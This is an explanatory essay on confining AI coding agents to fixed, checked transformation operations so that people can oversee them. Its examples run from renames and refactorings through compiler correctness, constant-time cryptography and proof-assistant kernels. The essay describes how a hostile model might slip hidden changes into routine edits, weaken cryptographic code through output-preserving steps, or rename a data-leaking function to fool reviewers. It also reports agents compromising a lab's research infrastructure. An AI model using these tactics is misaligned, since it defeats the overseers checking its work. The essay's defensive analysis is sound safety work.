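# Limiting AI systems to verifiable transformation operations as an aid to oversight

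## What it means to limit an AI to a fixed set of checked operations

The owners of an AI system that changes software can let it write any code, or they can restrict it to a fixed list of changes whose effects they know in advance. A restricted system selects a change from the list, and ordinary software makes the change only after checking that it is safe. Compiler writers, designers of programming tools and AI safety researchers have worked on versions of this arrangement, usually for different reasons. It could improve safety because people who cannot read everything an AI produces might still know which effects its changes cannot have had.

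Renaming a function is a good first example because people agree on what a correct result looks like. Suppose a billing program has a function called `calc`, code in 57 files calls it, and a programmer asks an AI system to rename the function `total`.

A model that edits text will search for the old name, open the files and rewrite the lines that mention it. It might miss a file or change a different function that is also called `calc`. It might also alter a rounding rule on the next line, either because the rule looked like a mistake or, in the case that worries safety researchers, because the model was using a routine task to hide a change nobody had asked for. The programmer then has to read or otherwise check the changed lines in 57 files to confirm that they contain only the rename.

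A model that works through a rename tool sends one request specifying the function and its new name. The tool has already parsed the program, so it can distinguish references to `calc` from an unrelated function with the same name. It finds every reference, checks whether the new name would clash with anything, and makes either all the edits or none. The programmer sees one line in a log and doesn't need to read the 57 files if they trust the tool.

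AI agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling other software, can already use such tools. The developers of the programming language Go have added a rename operation for agents to gopls, the program that analyses Go code for editors. The agent supplies a file, the item's current name and its new name, and gopls computes the edits across the whole project.

*Refactoring made right*, a post from the makers of Kiro, an Amazon coding assistant, compares the two methods on a smaller job: renaming a function with eight references and three imports across four files. The text-editing agent searched and edited its way through three of the files but missed the remaining references. A single call to a rename tool caught them all. This is a vendor's demonstration of its own product on one example, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename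 Refactoring* (2026), which deals with the harder case where one rename requires a family of related ones, attributes a language model's incomplete results to its limited context and its inability to interact with refactoring tools on its own. Stronger models will presumably miss fewer references, but programmers will still need to check each result.

### The basic terms

A transformation primitive, or *operation*, is a named, typed change that a system may request and that trusted software carries out. "Typed" means that each input must be of a stated kind. For example, a rename takes only a function and a new name, so a model cannot use it to insert a paragraph of code. The alternative is *free-form generation*, in which the model writes the new code, query or command itself, with no limit on its content.

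The *action space* is the set of all actions a system can take. A model that writes free-form code can in effect write any program, while a confined model can do only what its operations allow. The confined model's action space can still be very large, since even a single rename operation permits endless new names. The restriction works by fixing the kind of effect each action can have, so a long list of well-understood operations may be safer than a short list that includes one carelessly chosen operation.

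A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must and must not do. The rename is unusually easy to specify, because the program should do exactly what it did before, with `total` in place of `calc`. Most requests to programmers, such as "make the invoice page less confusing", come without a specification.

*Oversight* covers everything people do to find out what an AI system is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it. It includes reading code changes, approving actions before they happen, and running monitors, which are automated systems that check an AI's behaviour for signs of trouble.

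That leaves the *precondition*, a test that must pass before the software may apply an operation. Even a rename needs several. If one of the 57 files has a local variable called `total` and, a few lines further down, a call to `calc`, the rename would make that call refer to the variable instead of the function. The reverse happens when someone renames a local variable to `total` inside code that needs the function `total`, because the variable then hides the function. Comments in the source code of Go's tool describe both conflicts, along with the simpler one in which the new name already exists in the same block.

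In Go, an interface lists the methods that a type of data must have to be used in a certain way, and renaming a method can leave a type without a method it needs. So gopls also checks each place where the program converts the affected type to an interface, and it stops with an error if the rename would make any of those conversions invalid.

Even with all these tests, Go's developers say only that a rename should never introduce a compilation error. It may still introduce errors that appear only when the program runs, for example if the code inspects the names of its own parts while running, as some code that reads and writes data files does. "There is no substitute for good judgment and testing", they add. The tests can also be too strict. For example, gopls does not let a programmer merge two variables by giving them the same name. *Diagnosing Refactoring Dangers* (Brinksma, Wernsen and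 colleagues, 2024) describes both faults in refactoring tools generally. A tool's preconditions can be too weak, which lets incorrect changes through, or too strong, which blocks correct ones.

Researchers who use language models in compilers make much the same distinction between choosing and writing. In *The New Compiler Stack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 159 studies and sorted them partly by the role of the model. A "selector" receives the source code and a list of valid options, picks one, and leaves the compiler to perform the transformation. A "translator" rewrites the code itself, so its output needs separate checking. Zhang and colleagues consider selectors inherently safe because a valid choice guarantees a valid result, but they note that a selector cannot discover an optimisation that is not on the list. The guarantee also assumes that every option on the list is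 correct.

Giving a model an operation also doesn't confine it to that operation. An agent with a rename tool can usually still edit files directly, so the tool is useful but doesn't restrict what the agent can do. A programmer who sees a "rename" in the log knows about that one action, but not what else the agent may have done.

### Why the question has become pressing

When models wrote a few lines of code at a time and a person pasted them in, a programmer could read everything. That has changed quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still intervene often, including at least once in more than half of the agents'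 successes on tasks of four to eight hours. But agents also finish a substantial share of the work alone. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, Udinmwen (2026) gives OpenAI's figure for this share as 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

The leading laboratories also depend on AI for most of their code. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that went into the company's main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny, who had submitted 27 sets of changes one day and 22 the next, all written entirely by Claude. Probably no one could read 27 sets of changes in a day as carefully as a suspicious reader would want to.

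Anthropic says that human review of code "has become a new bottleneck". Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company notes that this measures quantity, not value. One response is to have another copy of the model review the code. Anthropic estimates that automated review by Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That is useful, but it would have missed the other two thirds, even though these were ordinary bugs that nobody had tried to hide.

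We cannot rely on monitoring to catch the rest either. OpenAI wrote in the same September post that "more capable systems can become harder to monitor". It had learned in July that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused part of its training while it hardened its systems and extended its monitoring. Outside reviewers cannot always make up for such gaps, because they may see little of the systems. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report for the evaluation group METR. They worked only from the company's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight.

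Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, expect agents to become so numerous and fast that people can observe only a small part of what they do. People asked to approve each action may tire and approve everything, and asking one AI to check another is a weak substitute, because models trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots. Gekker and colleagues therefore see pressure to build security properties into the structure of a system, so that nobody has to verify every change. Their own proposals are mostly about infrastructure, such as a proven limit on how much data an agent can send out of a network. A fixed set of operations applies the same thinking to the agent's edits. Several of these authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security assessments or tools for overseeing agents, and they could gain if organisations took the advice,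 but human attention is limited whether or not they do.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea has several sources. In the 1970s, Rod Burstall and John Darlington at Edinburgh showed how to turn a clear but slow program into a fast one using a short list of rewriting rules, each meant to preserve the program's results. In the same decade, Robin Milner and his colleagues built the proof assistant LCF, which let users construct theorems only through approved inference steps. Refactoring developed in the 1990s. William Opdyke's 1992 thesis at the University of Illinois specified the preconditions under which each program restructuring was safe, and Martin Fowler's 1999 book brought the practice to working programmers. Fowler defines refactoring as a change to the internal structure of software that preserves its observable behaviour, and Brinksma and colleagues adopt this definition.

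Language models that call tools arrived in the 2020s. In 2023, OpenAI let developers describe functions that its models could request, and a year later Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, the standard through which gopls now offers its rename operation to agents. The earlier work was mostly meant for cooperative users, who might make mistakes but had no wish to get round the rules. Its results on whether an operation is correct carry over to AI systems fairly directly, but Burstall and Opdyke had little reason to ask whether a capable agent would stay inside the set of operations.

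### The argument in seven premises

People who favour the restriction as an aid to oversight seldom write out the whole argument. As reconstructed here, it requires all of the following to be true.

1. Each operation keeps a stated property of the program, such as "it still compiles" or "it behaves as it did before".
2. The software that tests the preconditions and carries out the operation is correct.
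3. The AI has no other way to act.
4. The property survives any sequence of operations, however long and in whatever order the AI requests them.
5. The property is the one that the overseer cares about.
6. The AI can do enough useful work with the operations it has.
7. A record of operations is easier to review than free-form output.

Suppose that the operations preserve the property they were checked for, both individually and in sequence, that the underlying software has no relevant bugs, and that the AI cannot bypass the restriction. Then a program that had the property at the start still has it at the end, whatever the model was trying to do. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model being honest or competent, which explains much of its appeal to people who doubt both. But it can still be of little use. For example, an overseer who fears that an agent will leak customer records gains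 almost nothing from knowing that the code compiles.

The premises also call for different kinds of evidence. Mathematical proof can settle whether an operation preserves a property, at least for languages with an exact definition, and a tool's history of bugs is some evidence of how far to trust it. Someone has to inspect the machine and the network around it to find out whether the AI has another way to act. To measure how much useful work is lost, researchers can give the same tasks to a restricted model and an unrestricted one and compare the results. Measuring ease of review also requires experiments, in which reviewers examine real changes and try to find the bad ones.

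## What an operation can guarantee

A programmer who asks for a rename in a billing program usually wants the code to still compile and the program to produce the same invoices as before. An overseer may want a different guarantee, for example that the program doesn't send those invoices to anyone outside the company. A tool that provides any one of these guarantees could reasonably be called "safe", so it helps to separate them before asking which ones an operation can provide.

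### Four meanings of "safe"

The weakest guarantee is that the result *parses*, meaning that it follows the grammar of the programming language. The call `total("March")` parses even if `total` accepts only a list of invoices. Software can easily enforce grammar. For example, *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an editing interface for AI agents that rejects any edit with a syntax error. The interface guarantees nothing about what the edited code does.

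A program *type-checks* if every function and operator in it receives the kind of data that its declaration allows. A type checker would reject `total("March")` if `total` doesn't accept text. Code written by language models fails this test much more often than it fails to parse. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, found that 94% of the compilation errors in their models' TypeScript code were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. They then blocked the models from writing anything that could not be completed into a well-typed program. On tasks of writing and translating code, this cut compilation errors by more than half, but it raised the number of programs that worked correctly by only a relative 3.5% to 5.5%. A model that had solved 60 problems in 100 would now solve 62 or 63. The models were small by current standards, but type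 checking would miss the same kind of mistake in a stronger model's code, because a function that adds sales tax twice has the same type as one that adds it once.

Most refactoring tools aim to guarantee that the program behaves as before. AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues (2021), in *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring*, trace the standard definition to Opdyke, who required the same inputs to give the same outputs before and after the change. Opdyke listed seven properties for a tool to check. Most concern names, types and inheritance, such as the rule that no two classes may share a name, and a tool can test these mechanically. The last requires "semantically equivalent references and operations", which nearly restates the goal.

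Brinksma and colleagues give an example of a change that passes the type checker but still alters behaviour. A Java programmer moves a method into a class called `Target`, not knowing that `Target` has a subclass, a more specialised version of the class, which already contains a method with the same name and inputs. Java treats the subclass's method as a replacement for the moved one, so when an object belongs to the subclass, a call meant for the moved method runs the older, unrelated code. The program still compiles, and the refactoring tool in the version of the Eclipse editor they describe gave no warning.

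Finally, the result may *meet a stated policy or specification*, such as "customer records never leave the company's network". Preserving a program's behavior doesn't guarantee this, because the original program may already violate the policy. If the billing program has always sent a copy of each invoice to an outside server, then after a perfect rename it will parse, type-check and behave exactly as before, and so will still violate the policy.

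### Equivalence and refinement

"Same inputs, same outputs" is clear enough for a function that computes one number, but less clear for a program that writes files, runs indefinitely or may give several acceptable answers. A formal definition therefore starts by choosing *observables*, the effects that count when we compare two programs. For a complete program X, let obs(X) be the set of its possible observable results, each paired with the input that led to it.

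The definition also needs the idea of a *context*, which is a program with a gap in it. If C is a context and P is a piece of code that fits the gap, C[P] is the complete program that results. Then:

**P and Q are equivalent if obs(C[P]) = obs(C[Q]) for every context C.**

The words "every context" matter because code often stays in use after the program around it changes. Two versions of `total` might differ only when the list of invoices is empty, where one returns zero and the other crashes. If no part of the billing program supplies an empty list, the program behaves the same with either version. But the two versions aren't equivalent, because a colleague may later write a context that does supply one.

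Read strictly, this definition rules out even the rename, because a context that calls `calc` works with the old function and fails with the new one. A rename tool deals with this by changing the callers too, so its guarantee applies to the complete program, or to all the code that the tool can see and edit. That is enough for a private billing program but not for a published library, because the tool can't edit other people's programs that use the library.

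*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) defines equivalence over the possible runs of complete programs, without contexts, but makes the choice of observables explicit. One example compares a program that sets x to 5 and y to x + 1 with another that sets x to 3 and y to x + 3. Both programs end with y equal to 6. An attacker who sees only the final value of y cannot tell them apart, but one who also sees x can, so whether the programs are equivalent depends on what the attacker is assumed to see.

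*Refinement* is a one-way version of equivalence. **Q refines P if obs(C[Q]) is a subset of obs(C[P]) for every context C.** Q never does anything that P could not do, though P may have behaviors that Q lacks. Two programs are equivalent when each refines the other.

For example, suppose a specification says to list invoices by date and allows any order for invoices from the same day. Ann and Bob both have invoices dated 3 March. Program P picks the order at random, so its possible outputs are {Ann–Bob, Bob–Ann}. Program Q breaks ties alphabetically, so its only output is {Ann–Bob}. Q refines P, and anyone who relied only on the specification can accept Q as a replacement for P. P doesn't refine Q, and replacing Q with P could cause problems for anyone who relies on alphabetical order. Compiler writers often need refinement rather than equivalence, because languages such as C leave some choices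 to the compiler.

Refinement can expose secrets. Suppose a third program prints Ann–Bob if Ann has a confidential discount, and Bob–Ann otherwise. Either order is always allowed, so this program also refines P. But anyone who knows the rule can tell from the list whether Ann has the discount. Refinement preserves policies that we can test one run at a time, such as "never list a cancelled invoice", but it can break policies that depend on comparing runs, such as "the list reveals nothing about discounts".

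Preserving behaviour is enough to satisfy an overseer's policy if the original program meets the policy and the observables alone determine whether a program meets it. Every equivalent program then meets the policy too. The billing program that leaks invoices fails the first condition, and several of the cases below fail the second.

### Why the length of the sequence doesn't matter

If each operation produces a program equivalent to the one it was given, any sequence of operations does too, because equivalence is transitive. This holds even if an AI system requests thousands of operations in an order that nobody anticipated.

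Suppose P is equivalent to Q, and Q is equivalent to R. For any context C, the first equivalence gives obs(C[P]) = obs(C[Q]), and the second gives obs(C[Q]) = obs(C[R]). So obs(C[P]) = obs(C[R]) for every C, which means P is equivalent to R. Repeating the argument for each new step extends the result to a sequence of any length. The same proof works for refinement, because a subset of a subset is a subset.

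Even a hostile model cannot combine equivalence-preserving steps into a change of behaviour, which is a strong argument for restricted operations. Free-form editing has no comparable property, since a reviewer who has approved 40 edits still knows little about the 41st.

The proof needs every step to preserve the same observables. If one operation preserves outputs and running time and the next preserves only outputs, the pair preserves only outputs. The tool must also test each operation's preconditions on the program as it stands at that step. A rename to `total` that would be harmless at first may cause a name clash after 30 other changes.

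Whether an operation can guarantee that it preserves behaviour also depends on its size. Brinksma and colleagues divide each refactoring into "microsteps" that add or remove a single element of the program, and these generally don't preserve behaviour individually. For example, moving a method into a class may create a duplicate there, which a later microstep removes. The whole move can still be safe, but an agent that could request the microsteps separately could stop halfway. A tool therefore has to offer the complete refactoring as one operation and make either all of the changes or none.

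The proof also assumes that the operations preserve behaviour, which is a stronger claim than that they have passed some tests. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to invent 20 new "semantic preserving" transformations and to write programs that apply them. It checked the transformations by running the changed program's unit tests, which cover only some of the program's possible inputs. If an operation of this kind went wrong on average once in every 1,000 uses, and the errors were independent, a sequence of 1,000 uses would be free of errors only about 37% of the time. A model that was looking for errors could cause them much more often than chance would, because it could seek out the cases where the operation fails.

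Outside source code, there is often no property that every step preserves, so an agent may be able to cause harm by combining permitted actions, such as reading a file and sending an email.

### Calls by name and rounded sums

Some programs use *reflection*, which lets running code look up its own parts by name. Suppose the billing program reads a settings file containing the line `invoice_rule = calc` and then calls whichever method has that name. A rename tool that searches the source code will find the ordinary calls to `calc` but miss the name in the settings file. After the rename, the program looks for `calc`, finds nothing and stops with an error.

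A second rename can make this worse. Suppose the program also contains `calc_2019`, an obsolete method with the old tax rates. Renaming `calc` to `total` frees the name `calc`, so a model can then rename `calc_2019` to `calc`. The settings file now selects the old rates, so the program issues wrong invoices without an error message. The tool's checks for clashing names would pass both times. This doesn't contradict the proof about sequences, because the first rename had already changed the program's behaviour. The tool's designers had, in effect, left calls by name out of the contexts they considered.

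In general, no tool can find every call made through reflection by reading the code, since a program may assemble the method's name while it is running. The tool could refuse to rename anything in a program that uses reflection, but it would then refuse many harmless renames. It could instead keep a small method called `calc` that passes every call on to `total`. The settings file would still work, and the second rename would fail because the name `calc` would still be taken.

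Arithmetic causes a different problem, because rounding on a computer can make a sum depend on how its terms are grouped. For example, (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1, while 10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) gives 0. Double precision, the format that most software uses for numbers with a fractional part, stores 53 binary digits of each number. Between about 9 × 10^15 and twice that, it can represent only even whole numbers. The exact value of −10^16 + 1 is odd, so the computer rounds it to −10^16, which makes the second sum 0.

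Operations that reorder a loop or divide a long sum between several processors can regroup additions in this way. If the observables include the exact result, the tool must forbid such changes and give up some speed. If they include the result only to within a tolerance, the tool can allow more changes, but the proof about sequences no longer works. P may be within one cent of Q, and Q within one cent of R, while P and R are two cents apart. After 500 such steps, an invoice could be wrong by five dollars even though each step was within the limit. The tool could avoid this drift by comparing each new version with the original program instead of the previous version.

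### Correct compilers and insecure programs

Compilers offer the best evidence on what happens when observables leave out something that matters. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions and applies a fixed set of optimisations, many of which researchers have proved correct. D'Silva and colleagues use the term *correctness-security gap* for cases where a correct optimisation, implemented without bugs, removes a protection that the programmer put in the source code.

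In their best-known example, a function reads a password into memory, computes a scrambled version of it, and then overwrites the original with zeros so that nobody can recover it. Compilers routinely delete writes that nothing reads, an optimisation called *dead store elimination*. The function never reads the zeros, so a compiler may delete the step that writes them. The function still returns the same value, but the password stays in memory, where an attacker who finds a bug elsewhere in the program may be able to read it.

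*Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, where the compiler could remove an instruction to wipe sensitive data from the random-number generator. The developers replaced the instruction with a special wiping function that was meant to survive optimisation. They later had to patch that function twice, once because of an optimisation in the GCC compiler and once because of the Clang compiler.

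D'Silva and colleagues attribute the gap to how researchers prove compilers correct. The proofs describe an idealised machine in which a function's local variables cease to exist when the function returns. On a real machine, their values remain in memory until something overwrites them. The idealised machine also omits details of timing and power consumption. Even a valid proof about such a machine therefore doesn't show whether compiled code resists attacks that use these details.

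Checking that an operation preserves security can be far harder than checking that it is correct. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) show that a checker can decide in polynomial time, which is usually reasonably fast, whether a particular removal of dead stores is correct, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether the removal has introduced a new leak. They therefore propose an approximate method that never approves a leaky removal but sometimes rejects a harmless one. They also show that security does follow from correctness for several other compiler transformations, so an overseer needs to check whether it does for each operation separately.

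Xu and colleagues looked for security bugs introduced by correctly working compilers. They spent about 1,500 hours reviewing 4,827 candidate reports and confirmed 122 bugs. Of these, 27 involved properties that the language's rules do not cover, such as how long a secret stays in memory. The other 95 arose because the compiler relied on an assumption that conflicted with what the programmer was trying to do. For example, a programmer may test whether adding 10 to a number makes it smaller, which would show that the result was too large to store. The rules of C let the compiler assume that this never happens to ordinary signed integers, so it may delete the test. Such a compiler is guaranteed to preserve behaviour only for programs that follow every rule of the language, and nobody checks whether they do.

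People don't always agree on what belongs in this category. *CISB-Bench* (Pradhan, Saini and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes ordinary compiler errors with security consequences, and classifies 280 of 429 small programs as examples. The programs were selected for review because they looked like promising candidates, so the proportion doesn't show how common the problem is. The two reviewers initially disagreed about 60 of the programs, even though they had the code and a written guide. An overseer who wants operations to "preserve security" will first have to define that phrase more precisely.

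#### Running time as a leak

Cryptographic software has to hide its secret keys from attackers who can measure how long it takes to run. Suppose a program must choose between two values, x and y, according to one secret bit. If the code says "if the bit is 1, use x; otherwise use y", the processor may take slightly different amounts of time for the two cases, and an attacker who makes enough measurements can work out the bit. Careful programmers instead write *constant-time* code. They turn the bit into a mask of all ones or all zeros and combine it with both x and y to select the right value, so the program follows the same path in either case.

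Compilers can recognise that this arithmetic is a roundabout way of choosing between two values and replace it with code that makes the choice directly. The new code produces the same outputs but no longer provides the protection.

Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, measured how often compilers introduce leaks of secret data into cryptographic code. They compiled eight widely used cryptographic libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, for six types of processor. They ran the compiled programs with different secret keys and looked for differences in the instructions executed or the memory addresses used. Of the 5,716 programs, 7.5% took at least one path that depended on a secret, and 6.4% used at least one memory address that did. The compilers had introduced such leaks into five of the eight libraries, including the one from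 Project Everest, whose developers had formally verified that its source code was free of them.

These figures don't show how many of the programs an attacker could exploit, and the method may have missed some leaks. Schneider and colleagues also had to filter out, partly by hand, leaks that programmers had written into the source code. *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?* (Gerlach, Pietsch and Schwarz, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 93 of 127 algorithms with violations. But that count includes leaks that were already in the source, so it is weaker evidence of what compilers do.

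*Fun with flags* (Geimer and Maurice, 2025) traced individual leaks to the optimisations responsible. In one case, LLVM first simplified the mask arithmetic in an encryption routine into a single "select" instruction. This step was harmless, because the processor had a constant-time instruction for selecting a value. A later optimisation turned the selection into a branch and moved it outside a loop. When Geimer and Maurice switched off that optimisation, a different one introduced a branch, and when they switched off both, a third did the same. Each step preserves the program's outputs, so the whole sequence does too, as the proof shows. The proof does not cover constant-time behaviour, because the later steps were not required to preserve it.

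After disabling three optimisations in each compiler, Geimer and Maurice no longer found any compiler-introduced leaks in their constant-time test programs. The largest average slowdown was 3.3%, and the differences were within the normal variation between measurements. They identified these optimisations by hand and acknowledge that others may also introduce leaks. Still, their result suggests that it is practical to give an AI system a separate, shorter list of operations for code that has to preserve more than its outputs.

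Another approach is to add an operation that provides the missing guarantee. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a proposed instruction that chooses between two values, and that LLVM would have to keep constant-time through every stage of compilation. LLVM's *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2026) shows that the change was still being tested in late May 2026, when the only failure in a test run was in the test for the new instruction.

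Researchers can also prove that a compiler keeps constant-time code constant-time. Geimer and Maurice point to an extension of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, that has this guarantee. *FreeSBee* (2026) adds a stage to CompCert that removes timing differences from the sensitive parts of a program, though its evidence comes from measurements and timing analysis of a test application. Few developers use such compilers, which support fewer processors and produce slower code than mainstream ones.

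Treating everything as observable, including the exact running time, would prohibit nearly all optimisations, because they are supposed to change the running time. D'Silva and colleagues cite a fivefold slowdown for a compiler that keeps its output in lockstep with the source. The CompCert extension uses a weaker and more useful condition, under which the running time may change so long as it doesn't start to depend on a secret.

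### What the overseer still has to review

An operation that preserves behaviour also preserves bugs. If the billing program overcharged every customer by a cent before 400 refactorings, it will still do so afterwards. The operation also preserves any back door, a hidden way into the program that somebody planted earlier. This matters particularly when the AI system wrote the original program without restrictions. Confining it to equivalence-preserving operations from then on would limit the new harm it could do, but would not remove any bugs or back doors already there.

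Someone who has carefully reviewed the starting program doesn't have to repeat the review after every change, as long as the observables determine whether the program meets the policy and the operations preserve those observables.

The overseer still has reason to care which equivalent version the AI chooses, partly because some versions run much more slowly than others. To sort a million invoices, a simple method that compares every pair needs about 500 billion comparisons, while a good method needs about 20 million. Both produce the same list, so a definition of equivalence that ignores running time would let the AI replace the good method with the slow one, and the delay might look like an outage to customers.

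Security is a more serious concern. Compilers accidentally remove constant-time protections when optimizing code for speed. A model could deliberately make the same changes to weaken a cryptographic library, using only operations that preserve outputs, and every entry in the log would still be accurate.

Equivalent programs can also differ greatly in how easy they are to read. Hooda and colleagues combined their transformations into chains and tested the results on a model trained to recognise when two pieces of code do the same thing. The model's average distance between the original and transformed programs was 0.947, on a scale from 0 (a match) to 1 (no relation). Earlier sets of transformations had reached only 0.243. Human readers may do better or worse than the model, but the experiment shows how much a program's appearance can change while it still passes the same tests.

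Renaming is a much simpler operation, but it can mislead a reader too. If a function sends customer records to an outside server, a model can rename it from `sendToOutsideServer` to `saveBackup`. The program behaves exactly as before, but the next reviewer is less likely to notice the problem.

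## Allowing only valid steps versus checking the finished result

An overseer who has decided which property an AI's changes must keep can enforce it in two ways. A tool can offer only steps that keep the property, as a rename tool does. Or the AI can write anything, and a checker can reject any result that comes without a proof of the property. Under some conditions both methods give the same guarantee, although restricting the steps sounds stricter. The choice then depends on who must prove that the property holds and on how many good changes each method blocks.

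### Theorems that only the rules can create

*Proof assistants*, programs that help people write mathematical proofs and check every step, offer the cleanest example of restricting the steps. Robin Milner built the first version of LCF at Stanford in 1972. As Gordon recounts in *From LCF to HOL*, its users had a fixed set of proof commands that they couldn't easily extend, and long proofs used up the computer's memory. Milner's second version, at Edinburgh, solved both problems with one design:

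1. The system has a data type called "theorem". It is an *abstract* data type, which means that other code can store a theorem and pass it around but cannot make one directly.
2. The only functions that produce new theorems are the axioms and inference rules of the logic.
3. Users can write programs of any length and complexity that call these functions.
4. The programming language's type checker refuses to run a program that tries to make a theorem in any other way.

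If the system contains a theorem, some program must have derived it through the rules, so the system can discard the steps to save memory. The functions that apply the rules form the *kernel*, the small part of a proof assistant that alone determines which theorems are accepted.

HOL Light, a descendant of LCF, has ten inference rules, which Harrison lists in *HOL Light*. For example, REFL produces the theorem a = a for any expression a. MK_COMB takes the theorems f = g and a = b and produces f(a) = g(b). EQ_MP takes the theorems p = q and p, where p and q are statements, and produces q.

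Suppose that a program already has the theorem a = b and wants f(a) = f(b). This takes two lines, each of them one call to the kernel (the symbol ⊢ marks a theorem):

1. ⊢ f = f (REFL)
2. ⊢ f(a) = f(b) (MK_COMB, from line 1 and ⊢ a = b)

None of the ten rules turns an equation round, but a program can derive b = a in three more lines. HOL Light treats the equals sign as a function that takes the left side first and then the right side. With this function in place of f, line 2 becomes ⊢ (a =) = (b =), where "(a =)" means the test "is a equal to this?". Then:

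3. ⊢ a = a (REFL)
4. ⊢ (a = a) = (b = a) (MK_COMB, from lines 2 and 3)
5. ⊢ b = a (EQ_MP, from lines 4 and 3)

A user can package these five calls as a new command and build larger commands on top of it. One of Harrison's commands, which proves facts about inequalities between real numbers, takes up several dozen pages of code. A bug in it would normally cause an error, or at worst produce a different theorem that is still true. In an example from Harrison's 2009 talk, also titled *HOL Light*, using the command once runs about 50,000 primitive steps. Nobody needs to read those steps, or the code that chose them, to trust the theorem, even if a hostile AI wrote the code.

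The rules themselves still have to be right. Gordon describes early HOL rules for introducing definitions. These rules seemed obviously correct, but two users independently found that they could lead to contradictions, from which a program could have proved anything. Adding conditions to the rules fixed the problem. Newer systems can have errors too, and a bug in the kernel of the proof assistant Lean became known in July 2026.

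### Deriving programs in the same way

The rewriting rules of Burstall and Darlington (1977) apply to programs written as equations. *Unfolding* replaces a function call with the function's definition, and *folding* does the reverse. A programmer can also define new functions and apply laws such as x + y = y + x.

In *Rules and Strategies for Program Transformation*, Pettorossi and Proietti start one example with a program that adds up the even numbers in a list. The function `even` builds a second list of the even numbers, and `sum` adds them up. The derivation below removes the second list by introducing a function h. Here "a : rest" stands for a list that begins with a.

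```
h(list) = sum(even(list))                                   define h

h(a : rest)
 = sum(even(a : rest))                                      unfold h
 = sum(if odd(a) then even(rest) else a : even(rest))       unfold even
 = if odd(a) then sum(even(rest)) else sum(a : even(rest))  move sum inside
 = if odd(a) then sum(even(rest)) else a + sum(even(rest))  unfold sum
 = if odd(a) then h(rest) else a + h(rest)                  fold, twice
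```

h gives 0 for an empty list. The new program goes through the list once, skipping odd numbers and adding even ones. An AI limited to these rules could make many other choices, but it couldn't produce a program that returns the sum of the odd numbers.

An AI system limited to valid transformation steps could still produce a program that never finishes. If it folds the definition h(list) = sum(even(list)) using that same definition, it replaces sum(even(list)) with h(list) and gets h(list) = h(list), which runs forever. Pettorossi and Proietti explain that the rules preserve only *partial correctness*, meaning that if the new program finishes, it gives the same answer as the old one. Anyone who needs the new program to finish has to check that separately.

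The rule for defining new functions also needs a limit. Zhu (1994), in *How powerful are folding/unfolding transformations*, notes that if programmers could add any equations they liked, they could add those of a different program and then discard the original. That would make the other operations pointless. Zhu therefore forbids new equations that redefine existing functions, a restriction that Burstall and Darlington had not spelled out.

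Ralph-Johan Back and Carroll Morgan developed the *refinement calculus*, which starts from a specification instead of a program. Morgan's *The specification statement* (1988) extended a programming language so that unfinished designs could mix instructions with specifications of the parts still to be written. In Back and von Wright's *Refinement Calculus* (1997), each step must preserve the correctness of the version before it.

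In *Advanced Computing Concepts for Engineering*, Norvell (2012) derives a program that swaps the values of x and y using a spare variable t. Angle brackets enclose the part that is still only a specification, x′ and y′ are the final values, and "t := x" means "set t to the value of x".

```
   ⟨x′ = y and y′ = x⟩
=  t := x ; ⟨x′ = y and y′ = t⟩
=  t := x ; x := y ; ⟨x′ = x and y′ = t⟩
⊑  t := x ; x := y ; y := t
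```

The last step uses ⊑ ("is refined by") because the specification allows any final value of t, while the program gives it a particular one. A programmer who forgets about t and starts with x := y loses the original value of x and cannot continue with the law used in the first two steps.

Some steps in the calculus need a proof of their own. One entry in a list of *Refinement Laws* lets a programmer replace a requirement with a stricter one if the stricter one implies the original. Replacing "list invoices by date" with "list invoices by date, then by name" clearly meets this condition. In other cases the implication could be as hard to prove as any theorem in mathematics, so a tool that restricts the steps may still need a proof checker to test their preconditions.

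#### AlphaTensor

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) is an early example of a neural network restricted in this way. It searched for ways to multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) using as few multiplications as possible. The standard method needs eight multiplications for two 2×2 matrices, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven.

AlphaTensor treated the search as a game for one player. The game starts with T, a three-dimensional array of numbers that encodes the task of multiplying matrices of a given size. In each move, the player picks three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and subtracts from the array another array, u⊗v⊗w, whose entry at position (i, j, k) is uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ. Each move corresponds to one multiplication in the final algorithm. The game ends when only zeros are left, so after R moves the subtracted arrays must add up to the original:

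**T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + u₂⊗v₂⊗w₂ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R**

The R multiplications give the right answer exactly when this equation holds. A bad player may need too many moves or never finish, but it cannot finish with an incorrect algorithm. For 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1, AlphaTensor found a method that uses 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice.

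### Checking what someone else has written

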